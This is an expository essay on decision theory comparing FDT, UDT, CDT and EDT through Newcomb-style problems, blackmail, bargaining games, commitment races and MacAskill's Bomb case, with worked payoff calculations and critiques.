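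The older theories have related problems. An EDT agent who is certain what she will do can't calculate the expected value of doing anything else, because she would be conditioning on an event with probability zero. If she is almost certain, the calculation can mislead her. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disrupt its circuits. Taking that action would be evidence of damage, so the agent may judge a worse action to be better. A CDT agent has to treat her act as a single event that she can change on its own, although many transistors or neurons produce it. Still, she only has to imagine a break in physical causes, and Pearl showed how to calculate what follows from one, while nobody has done the same for breaks in logic.

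Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt to do so uses a graph in which one node represents the agent's program. The agent sets that node to each possible policy in turn, works out the effects on everything connected to it, and follows the policy with the highest expected value. This generalises the TDT calculation and works if someone supplies the right graph, but nobody knows how to construct one from a detailed description of the world. The agent would have to recognise her own program even if it was running elsewhere in a different language or someone had disguised it.

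Finding every exact copy wouldn't be enough, either. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's node needs one arrow from the agent's program and another from a source of randomness. The graph must also include people who have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks, and there is no general rule for how their conclusions would change if the agent's program returned a different output.

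The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The agent treats the world as a program that contains her and computes her payoff. She goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that one of her actions would lead to that payoff, and takes the first action for which she finds one. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to the game against a copy.

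1. She looks for a way to get 3. If she cooperates, so does her copy, and she gets 2. If she defects, so does her copy, and she gets 1. She finds no proof for either action.
2. She looks for a way to get 2. She can prove that cooperating leads to it, so she cooperates.

She doesn't have to locate her copy, because any proof about her payoff already takes it into account.

The first step avoids the problem with contradictions because Peano Arithmetic, as long as it proves only truths, cannot prove that she defects. If it could, it could also prove that she would get 3 by cooperating. She would then find that proof and cooperate, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false.

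This protection works only when the agent is analysing herself. Suppose another program can return High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code is only "return Low". Peano Arithmetic can prove that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore also that if it returned Med, the payoff would be 3. If the search considers Med before High, it picks Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program has any more options than a rock with "Low" written on it.

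The search is also limited because no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are trying to define the best choice, not to give a practical way to find it. More seriously, the agent needs to prove exactly what each action leads to, and she can't do that when the outcome depends on chance. Averaging over the possible outcomes would bring back the EDT agent's difficulty with events of probability zero. Both attempts therefore have trouble with an opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time, even though the arithmetic for that case takes only two lines.

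Later work has helped with parts of the problem. Levine describes logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved. It treats each statement as a stock and sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time and risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could use these prices to judge how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate. But it would still need to know what to assume about the world when it considers its own program returning a different output.

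MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT. An updateless EDT agent cooperates with her copy, and she avoids the question of logical impossibilities because she needs only observed correlations. They think she departs from FDT only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Accepting this would be a considerable concession for Yudkowsky, who used the similar chewing-gum case to argue against EDT.

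### An evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) avoids the problem of logical impossibilities by specifying which agents reason alike. He simulates a population of 10,000 agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the start, a third are Defectors, who stand in for CDT agents, a third are Cooperators, who always cooperate, and a third are FDT agents. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. These are the payoffs from the first table, tripled, with 1 added, so the 75% threshold still applies.

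Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type. The signal is right 90% of the time, and each of the two wrong types comes up 5% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal says "FDT" and defect otherwise. Topper's formulas give these average payoffs for the first generation:

| | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
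| **FDT agent** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| **Defector** | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperator** | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

In each generation, the agents play 100 games against random opponents. Then 1% of them reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% switch to a random type. Topper ran this for 750 generations, and FDT agents came to dominate. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

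When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65% accuracy, FDT agents eventually took over. One would expect this from Topper's assumptions. Let s be the signal's accuracy, and r the chance that an agent who appears to be FDT really is. Cooperating with that agent is better than defecting only if 2sr is more than 1. Once the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, this requires s to be above about 64%.

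Topper also tried starting with a large majority of Defectors. FDT agents still took over, but only because some agents switched type at random. Without random switching, Defectors continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. He reports that FDT agents began cooperating when the two groups were about equal. This is hard to reconcile with his formulas, which imply that FDT agents with a 90% signal should start cooperating once they make up about 6.5% of the population.

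The simulation's result depends heavily on who can recognise whom. FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types, and their whole advantage comes from meeting each other. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always choose alike, and he includes no type that imitates FDT agents. If some agents always defected but gave off the FDT signal 90% of the time, they would average 9.4 against FDT agents, who average only 6.7 against each other. FDT agents know how common each type is, so they would stop cooperating if imitators were too common, but then they would do no better than Defectors.

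A much simpler agent that followed the fixed rule of cooperating when the signal indicates an FDT agent would earn just as much without reasoning about shared computations, provided others recognised it as they recognise FDT agents. So the simulation supports cooperating with agents one can recognise as similar, but it doesn't show that FDT is the right way to reason. Topper acknowledges that his FDT agents are crude. They respond to the signal instead of to what they believe, so even when everyone is an FDT agent and knows it, they defect after a wrong signal and average 6.7 when they could have had 7.

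The results of his other simulations also depend on how he sets up the contest. In one, agents guess a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the average guess, and a third of them guess at random. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right if the random guesses average 50, and CDT agents guess 23.68. But Topper has each CDT agent ignore all other CDT agents when she estimates the average. CDT doesn't require this, because a CDT agent can predict what others like her will guess without believing that her own guess affects theirs. Topper concedes that his CDT agents are rather shallow in this game.

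Duclaux and colleagues also ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which the more successful strategies spread. Their players were programs with partial information about each other, and cooperation spread further when the programs had more information. These programs didn't use FDT, which suggests that Topper's result comes more from agents' ability to recognise each other than from how his FDT agents reason.

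## Threats, unequal offers and predictors weaker than the agent

In most of the cases so far, the predictor had something to give the agent, but a predictor may also want to take something from her. Defenders of TDT and UDT claim that their agents do better against such predictors too, and Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to extortion among the advantages of FDT.

### Blackmail

Suppose a blackmailer has a woman's private letters and is deciding whether to demand $10,000 for them. Publishing them would cost the woman $100,000 and the blackmailer $5,000 in legal trouble, but the blackmailer will still publish them if she makes the demand and the woman doesn't pay.

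| | Victim | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | $0 | $0 |
| **Threat, victim pays** | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Threat, victim refuses** | −$100,000 | −$5,000 |

Once the threat has arrived, CDT and EDT agents both pay, because they would rather lose $10,000 than $100,000. A blackmailer who foresees this will threaten them. A UDT agent evaluates policies as if no threat had yet been made. If the blackmailer always predicts correctly, a policy of paying costs her $10,000 and a policy of refusing costs her nothing, because the blackmailer would lose $5,000 by threatening someone who refuses. She therefore adopts the policy of refusing and is never threatened.

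A CDT agent would also want to bind herself to refuse, if she could do so before the blackmailer made a forecast. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* explores the idea that FDT and its relatives aren't really rivals to CDT and should be called "commitment theory".

The blackmailer has to be a good judge of people for refusing to pay off. If she is right with probability p and threatens only those she takes for payers, payers lose on average

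10,000p

and refusers lose

100,000(1 − p).

Refusers do better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 99%, payers lose $9,900 on average and refusers $1,000, but at 90%, payers lose $9,000 and refusers $10,000. The threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing does better even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because a refuser who is threatened by mistake loses ten times as much as a payer who is threatened.

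Even when the prediction is 99% accurate, one refuser in a hundred gets the threat anyway. If she follows her policy, she loses $100,000 when she could have paid $10,000. Someone who cares only about what actually happens to her will pay. A UDT agent accepts the larger loss because she still counts the 99 cases in which refusing protected her, just as she still counts the heads outcome after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging.

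The case for refusing also depends on the blackmailer choosing whom to threaten by predicting what each person would do. With these payoffs, she gains on average by threatening anyone who has more than a one-in-three chance of paying. If nine people in ten pay and her predictions are right 90% of the time, someone she predicts will refuse still has a 50% chance of paying, so she threatens everybody. Refusing then only raises the loss from $10,000 to $100,000.

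Other blackmailers might make threats out of spite, or because they decided to before thinking about their victims. Suppose some blackmailers threaten everyone, while the rest predict with 99% accuracy who would pay and threaten only those they expect to. Paying is then the better policy if more than about 9% of blackmailers threaten everyone. An agent could try to pay only the blackmailers who would have threatened her whatever her policy was, but that would give every blackmailer a reason to pretend to be one of them.

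Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which uses "logical decision theory" as a collective name for TDT, UDT and FDT, describes a letter that extorts money without making a threat. The writer, who is known to be truthful and good at predicting people, asks the owner of an apartment building for $1,000. The writer tells her that exactly one of two things is true: her building has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, or the writer predicted that she would send the money.

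An EDT agent sends it, because refusing would be bad news about her building. But suppose the writer never errs and sends the letter only when it is true. If t is the probability of termites, owners who would pay lose on average

1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)

and owners who would refuse lose 1,000,000t. Owners who would pay get the letter only when they have no termites, and refusers get it only when they do. Paying never removes a termite, so a UDT agent refuses. A CDT agent refuses too, and this case therefore counts only against EDT.

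### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; if she refuses, neither gets anything. Arbital compares this to a town with only one used car for sale, worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between would benefit both, but the price determines how they divide the $3,000 gain.

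A CDT responder accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her $1. A CDT proposer who knew that the responder would refuse anything under $9 would offer $9. According to Arbital, an agent who follows a logical decision theory gets $9 from a CDT agent as either proposer or responder, provided they know each other's code.

Two such agents can't both get $9 from each other. If the proposer is set on offering $1 and the responder on refusing anything below $9, both get nothing. A responder who accepts every offer will get bad ones, but refusing every offer below a fair share is also risky, because people may disagree slightly about what is fair. If one player thinks $5 is fair and the other sincerely thinks $4.99 is, they lose the whole $10 over a one-cent difference.

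Arbital's proposal is that the responder accept any offer she considers fair and accept lower offers only some of the time. If she considers $5 fair, she accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, a proposer would average exactly $5 whatever she offered. Raising the fraction to a power slightly above 1 makes every unfair offer slightly worse for her than a fair one.

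| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **$4** | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| **$3** | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| **$2** | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| **$1** | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

When the proposer tries to keep $9, the responder accepts just under five times in nine. A proposer who sincerely offers $4.99 still succeeds 99.8% of the time.

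The three-cent penalty for greed may be too small. Suppose 1% of responders accept anything and the rest follow Arbital's rule. A proposer who offers $1 then averages $5.01, slightly more than the $5 she would get by offering half. Responders could prevent this by raising the exponent, but would then lose more in honest disagreements. Responders who use the rule must also assume that $5 is the fair share. Arbital admits that nobody has derived either the rule or its idea of fairness from more basic principles.

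Arbital extends the method to threats with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player can also launch a nuclear attack, leaving both with −$100. The other payoffs are the same as in the earlier game against a copy, but in dollars, so someone who defects against a cooperator gets $3. One player says she will defect and threatens to attack unless the other cooperates. Arbital suggests that the victim give in with probability 98.8% and otherwise launch an attack of her own. The blackmailer then averages $1.76, less than the $2 she could have had by cooperating.

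If the threat comes anyway, though, the victim averages −$1.20, whereas she would have got $0 by giving in and $1 from mutual defection. She would be better off if she had never learned what the other player intended. According to Arbital, a decision theory is probably faulty if its players do worse than they would without any coordination. Arbital also discusses an alternative in which everybody ignores blackmail entirely. This would require a definition of blackmail that nobody could evade by claiming to enjoy nuclear war for its own sake, or by making themselves enjoy it.

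### A program that always demands $9

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar game between a human and a UDT agent who can simulate her completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't quite know how UDT works, but she has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so because $1 is better than nothing, and the human gets $9 despite being the weaker predictor.

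The human didn't need to reason, since a program that only outputs 9 would also get $9 from this agent. The example leads to a short proof about every decision rule, which starts from what an agent following any given rule does against the program.

- Suppose she always writes 1. Now let her play against another agent with the same rule. The program would get $9 from that opponent. But two identical agents in identical positions must have the same average payoff, and they have at most $10 to share, so she averages at most $5.
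- Suppose she sometimes writes another number. She gets nothing when she does, so someone who always wrote 1 would do better against the program than she does.

Either way, there is a game in which another player in her place would have got more. No decision rule wins if "winning" means doing at least as well in every problem as anyone else would have in the same position. The proof applies to CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT alike.

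Two programs that demand $9 get nothing from each other, so the proof doesn't show that demanding $9 is a good rule. The proof also doesn't contradict the claim that no one can beat Gloria on decision-determined problems, because the payoffs don't stay fixed for an agent playing against her own copy. The program gets $9 by writing 9, but if the agent's reasoning led her to write 9, her copy would write 9 too and both would get nothing.

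She may still wish she were the program. Whether becoming it would help depends on why her opponent yields. An opponent who yields to anyone who is going to write 9 would also yield to an agent who had rewritten herself to do so. Another opponent might yield only to programs that have always demanded $9, not to agents who turned themselves into one. The payoff would then depend on the player's history as well as her number, so the game would closely resemble those in which someone rewards the rule itself.

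Arbital's acceptance rule reduces what the program can gain. If the agent writes 1 just under five times in nine and a higher number otherwise, the program averages $4.97, so nobody could profit by sending it to play in their place. The agent averages $0.55, which is 45 cents less than she would get by always yielding. Accepting that loss discourages people from sending the program because they expect her to yield, but it gains her nothing if the program would have been there anyway.

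### The race to commit first

If an agent gives in to whatever she predicts the other player will do, the other player gains by committing before she makes her prediction. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes agents who choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.

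The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Goes straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can expect the other driver to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

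Let h be a driver's estimate of the chance that the other has already committed to going straight, and suppose that two drivers who both wait will both swerve. Committing at once is then worth 3 − 13h and waiting to see is worth 2 − h, so she should commit at once if h is below 1/12, or about 8%. Two drivers who each put the chance at 5% will both commit and get −10 each. Both calculated correctly, but each was too confident that the other would wait.

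In the game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other driver does can always avoid a crash, but if others know she will do this, they can go straight and make her swerve. They can't do this to a driver who commits early, but she has to rely on what she believed before she had learned much. An agent therefore has to weigh the benefits of learning against the bargaining power she gets by committing first.

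She can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned, and others could still influence it. Just thinking about the other player can have the same effect as watching her, so Kokotajlo says that "first" refers to how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments by the time she makes her own, rather than to clock time.

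Defenders of updatelessness can point out that a UDT agent never needs to avoid information, because she can choose in advance a policy for responding to each thing she might learn. But she has to choose that policy using the beliefs she has at the time, and if those beliefs are poor, she may commit herself to ignoring information that would have saved her.

She could also plan to go straight with a small probability when the other driver has committed to doing so. With the payoffs above, a probability of 8% is enough to remove the incentive to commit, since the committed driver then averages 1.96, slightly less than the 2 she would get if both swerved. This is Arbital's acceptance rule again, and it has the same drawback, because the responding driver averages only 0.12 instead of the 1 she would get by swerving. The plan also doesn't deter a driver who commits without considering how anyone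 would respond.

Kokotajlo worries mainly about artificial agents, which might be able to bind themselves permanently by changing their own code. He imagines two that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but that define bullying by different formulas for dividing gains. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, this small disagreement leads to all-out war. He expects agents to weigh committing against thinking for longer, but he fears they will still commit too soon. He resolved to be updateless himself shortly after hearing of the idea, and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

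UDT agents may make commitment races worse. *Open-minded updatelessness* points out that agents known to be updateless have an advantage in these races over agents who update, so others may feel pressure to become updateless quickly. An agent who rushes may adopt a version of updatelessness that deals badly with possibilities she hadn't thought of.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

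### Agent Simulates Predictor

Being better at prediction can also hurt an agent outside bargaining. In a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out its forecast by simulating it step by step. The predictor can't simulate her this way, but it can still reason in general terms about how she decides.

The agent reasons as follows.

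1. She simulates the predictor and learns what the forecast is.
2. She now regards the forecast as settled. She calculated it directly, so she no longer thinks that it depends on what she will choose.
3. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes now gets her $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both.

The predictor can see that she will reason like this, so it leaves the closed box empty. She gets $1,000, as a CDT agent would. A simple program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can tell what it will do.

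The more powerful agent's mistake, if it is one, is much like refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging after seeing how the coin landed. Here she has updated on the result of a calculation, which she could in principle have done before the problem began.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Slepnev's formal version. The agent uses Soares and Fallenstein's proof search and can search every proof in Peano Arithmetic. The predictor uses the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. The agent can prove what the forecast is by writing out every step of the predictor's finite search, so she takes both boxes. The predictor finds a short proof that she will, so the closed box is empty.

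When the two exchange methods, the agent does well because she can trust the predictor without being able to simulate it. She now has the stronger axioms and a limited search, and the predictor searches all of Peano Arithmetic. She can't follow that search to its end, but she can prove from her axioms that Peano Arithmetic proves nothing false about what she will do. She can therefore show that the forecast will be "one box" exactly if she takes one box, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

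A commenter on the post suggests that the agent in the unsuccessful version may be right to take both boxes. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would yield nothing but can't prove that it would yield the million.

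It is also unclear how far the problem is decision-determined. A person might simulate the predictor, think at length, and then take one box anyway. If the predictor couldn't follow her reasoning, she might find the box empty even though she made the same choice as the simple program. Her payoff would then depend partly on how easy she was to predict.

### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

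The agent would do better if she chose her policy before working out the forecast. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) describes a way to do this with logical induction, which uses a market to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

1. The agent runs the market for a short time.
2. She uses its early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that says what to do given the prices the market reaches later.
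3. She runs the market for much longer and may learn the forecast.
4. She does what the policy says.

At the second step, she doesn't know the forecast, but she expects it to match her policy. A policy of taking one box, whatever the later prices show, therefore looks worth about $1,000,000, and taking both looks worth about $1,000, so she chooses to take one. The early calculation is short enough for the predictor to follow, so the predictor fills the box. Even if she later learns that it is full, she leaves the $1,000.

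(She can do very slightly better against a predictor who fills the box for anyone at least 95% likely to take one box. Taking both boxes 5% of the time would then get her $1,000,050 on average.)

Such an agent is updateless about logical facts, meaning she doesn't re-rank her policies when she learns the result of a calculation. The method also gives the updateless answer in other cases. She pays in counterfactual mugging on a digit of π if the digit is too hard to calculate in the early stage. She refuses to send money after getting the termite letter, because the chance of termites is the same under either policy.

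The method's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how long the early stage should last. If the stage is too long, the agent will already know the forecast when she chooses her policy. If it is too short, every later choice will depend on very crude beliefs. When the problem involves a digit of π, she must choose earlier, and knowing less, if the digit is easy to calculate than if it is difficult. Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principled way to decide when the agent should choose. His results show only that she eventually settles on good policies over a long series of problems. An agent who chose early enough to pass most of these tests would also take longer to reach sensible beliefs.

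In one of his examples, a man builds an agent to plant flowers but gives her goals that don't include flowers. He will run her only if he can predict that she will plant them. Planting is a nuisance to her, but she prefers it to never having existed. Once she knows she exists, she has no reason to plant anything. For him to run her, she has to choose her policy before she knows she exists, which may be impossible if her own existence is among the first things she knows.

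A commenter on the post warns that an artificial agent who ignores too much of what she has learned could hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one who takes too much of it into account could miss opportunities to cooperate.

The policy also stays fixed once the agent has chosen it. She can think further only in ways the policy allows, and Demski doubts that the approach will produce an agent who can keep reconsidering her policy and still be content with her own rule.

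He is also fairly sure that the method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, although he hasn't checked the proof in detail. The agent sometimes tries an option at random to learn what happens. A troll blows up a bridge if she crosses it as one of these experiments, but not if she crosses deliberately. If she starts out believing that the bridge is dangerous, she will cross only as an experiment, and the explosions will seem to confirm her belief. If she starts out believing that it is safe, she will eventually find an argument, based on Löb's theorem, that crossing is a bad idea. From then on, she will refuse to cross, even though crossing deliberately is safe. A shorter early stage only postpones this. The stage has to get longer from one problem to the next for her beliefs to improve, so it will eventually be long enough for her to find the argument.

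## The Bomb: following a good policy to a certain death

An agent who keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand may have to follow it even when she can see that it will kill her. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes such a case, which he calls Bomb.

You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. You are the last person in the universe, your life is happy, and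 nobody will ever predict your choices again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. She reasons that if her calculation returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, so the box would almost certainly contain no bomb and she would save $100. She leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem for the same reason, but there she can see that she will be rich anyway.

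### Two sums

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. Suppose for now that it saw the bomb and the note, so the predictor was forecasting what you would do on seeing them. Let e be her error rate, and let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Before the forecast, a policy of taking the left box despite the bomb costs on average

eD

and a policy of taking the right box costs

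100(1 − e)

because someone with that policy can still take the left box for nothing if she finds it empty. With D at $1 trillion, the costs are as follows.

| | Average cost before the forecast | Cost to someone who sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **Would take the left box** | a trillionth of a dollar | her life |
| **Would take the right box** | just under $100 | $100 |

Of a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, about one burns and the rest pay nothing. Of the same number who would take the right box, all but about one pay $100.

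Both sides accept these figures. They disagree about which column a decision should answer to once the agent has seen the bomb.

An FDT agent takes the left box only because the predictor is so good. If D is $1 trillion, she takes the right box when the predictor errs more than about once in ten billion times. Even a slight doubt about the predictor can change her choice. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was one chance in a billion that the predictor had just tossed a coin. The policy of taking the left box would then cost her $500 on average, so she would pay the $100 instead. One of MacAskill's commenters took the right box for a similar reason, saying that you are more likely to be wrong about the predictor. MacAskill is entitled to rule out such doubts, but some of our horror at the left box may still come from them.

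Another commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. If the predictor errs 5% of the time, the average cost, judged beforehand, is $50 for taking the left box and $95 for taking the right. But one left-taker in twenty has to pay $1,000 when she could plainly have paid $100. This version raises the same dispute without a horrible death or astronomical odds.

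### MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections

MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If someone is certain what situation she is in and what each option would bring her, she should take the option that brings her the most, since she has no need to average over possible outcomes. An FDT agent who takes the left box violates this principle. MacAskill thinks we are certain of whatever counts as our evidence. Even if nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, he thinks a principle about near-certainty would work just as well. He finds taking the left box much harder to accept than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

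Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares' paper for a philosophy journal, makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this reason is irrelevant because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for somebody who has already received the threat.

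Behind this is a distinction between having a disposition and acting on it. It may be worth being the kind of person who refuses, but according to Schwarz that doesn't make it rational to refuse once a blackmailer has threatened you anyway. (He adds that someone could just as well punish people for using FDT.)

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to compare how the theories do in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it, and by that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. The table has a column for each test. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one, just as he can't prove from neutral premises that one should pay the blackmailer.

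He also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make people miserable. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would ruin his life. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. If a happy life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 2 and no life 0, and he would have had a one in ten chance of being born if FDT recommended childlessness, then FDT gives having children an expected value of 2 and having none a value of 1 (a tenth of 10). He therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position has none and is happy.

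A commenter objected that the father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on without end. Schwarz replied that the father's choice is only probable, and said he couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. A defender of FDT could find one only if the average included people who were never born. That is harder to accept than the average in the Bomb, where a living person at least had better prospects before the forecast.

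### "You will almost never be there"

Defenders of FDT reply that the situation, as described, is almost impossible, because someone who would take the left box sees a bomb there only once in a trillion trillion times. In his comments on MacAskill's paper, Demski compares her to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost, since losing doesn't show that the bet was bad. Another commenter, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that MacAskill's objection is like calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

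But those passengers boarded without knowing their plane would crash, while the agent in the Bomb can see what will happen to her, like a passenger who sees from the steps that the engine is on fire. A defender of FDT can reply that refusing to board burning planes doesn't make planes burn more often, whereas the predictor sets a bomb for people who would avoid a visible one, so they nearly always find a bomb and pay $100.

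An agent who sees the bomb therefore has strong evidence about which box she will take. If she began by thinking she was equally likely to take either, she should now be almost certain that she will take the right box. If the predictor never erred, nobody who would take the left box could ever see the bomb.

Rarity can't be the whole defence, though. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that it doesn't matter how rare a bomb is once you can see one, and adds a case where the unpleasant choice isn't rare at all. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and works out, with 99.9% accuracy, who would cut off their own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. He wakes only those who he thinks would do it. Let W be the value of waking and L the cost of losing the leg. People who would cut off the leg average

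0.999(W − L)

and people who wouldn't average

0.001W.

Cutting off the leg is therefore the better policy as long as losing it is less than about 99.9% as bad as never waking. Of those who have this policy, 999 in every 1,000 wake up and have to carry it out, so a defender of FDT can't reply that they will almost never face the choice. She can reply that the case is Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of money and has thirty years to do it, and that anyone who thinks it rational to pay the driver should explain why cutting off the leg is different.

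Several commenters objected to Guaranteed Payoffs by citing the hitchhiker, whom the principle forbids to pay once she is in town. The commenter with the plane gave another example. A predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a coin toss. If you win, you can collect only if the predictor thinks you would have paid after losing, and whether you pay affects nothing else in your life. People who would pay gain 50 cents on average, and everyone else gets nothing, yet Guaranteed Payoffs forbids the losers to pay. These examples show that the principle rules out much more than choosing to burn to death, but they won't persuade MacAskill, who can say that an honest person pays even though paying isn't the act that serves her best.

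Demski scores a rule by its average result over a whole problem, and he thinks a problem's description should include how agents come to face it. MacAskill's description includes an error rate, which implies that the box with the bomb could have been empty. If he had described only a bomb, an empty box and a charge of $100, with no predictor, an FDT agent would take the right-hand box.

MacAskill doubts that one should judge choices by prior probabilities. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thinks an agent who maximises expected value on her prior would still choose avocado. Demski answers that such an agent chooses a complete policy, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value on the prior than "eat avocado". Demski is right, since an updateless policy can respond to evidence, as it did with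 the urn of red and white balls.

### What the simulation saw

The calculations above assumed that the simulation saw a bomb. Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of MacAskill's paper that if it saw an empty left box, the case is no objection to UDT. Anyone would take the left box when it was visibly empty, so the predictor would forecast "left" for everybody. A person who nevertheless saw a bomb would know that the predictor had made a mistake. Her response to a bomb would not have affected the forecast, so a UDT agent would pay the $100.

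If the simulation did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, concluded that you should take the left box because you are almost certainly the simulation. But that is true only if you are going to take the left box, in which case your simulation always sees a bomb and the real you hardly ever does. If you are going to take the right box, both see a bomb, so you are about equally likely to be either. Armstrong's reason for taking the left box therefore works only for people who were already going to take it. He would take the right box if the predictor had made her forecast without simulating anyone.

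Wei Dai thinks the Bomb is a successful objection to UDT for people who care only about themselves. Such a person can reason that if she is a simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, the left box will kill her, so she should take the right box. A UDT agent can't reason like this, because her values don't single out one person as herself. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking the left box before opening her eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but said he didn't know how to answer someone who points out that she never made that commitment.

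### Predictors who don't simulate anyone

An FDT agent takes the left box only if she thinks the forecast depended on her calculation, and MacAskill's other objections are about when it does. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would then take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. MacAskill says FDT loses much of its appeal as a result, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods.

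Several of his readers were happy to take both boxes here. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else, an English player gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. They seem right about this version, which resembles Newcomb's Soda.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations can change abruptly. Suppose a brain lesion makes people take one box and also physically causes that box to be full. An FDT agent with the lesion takes both boxes. If instead somebody examines the lesion and fills the box for anyone who has it, MacAskill expects the agent to take one box, because somebody is now predicting her choice. One can then imagine examiners who understand less and less of what they are doing, until at some point the agent must switch to taking both boxes.

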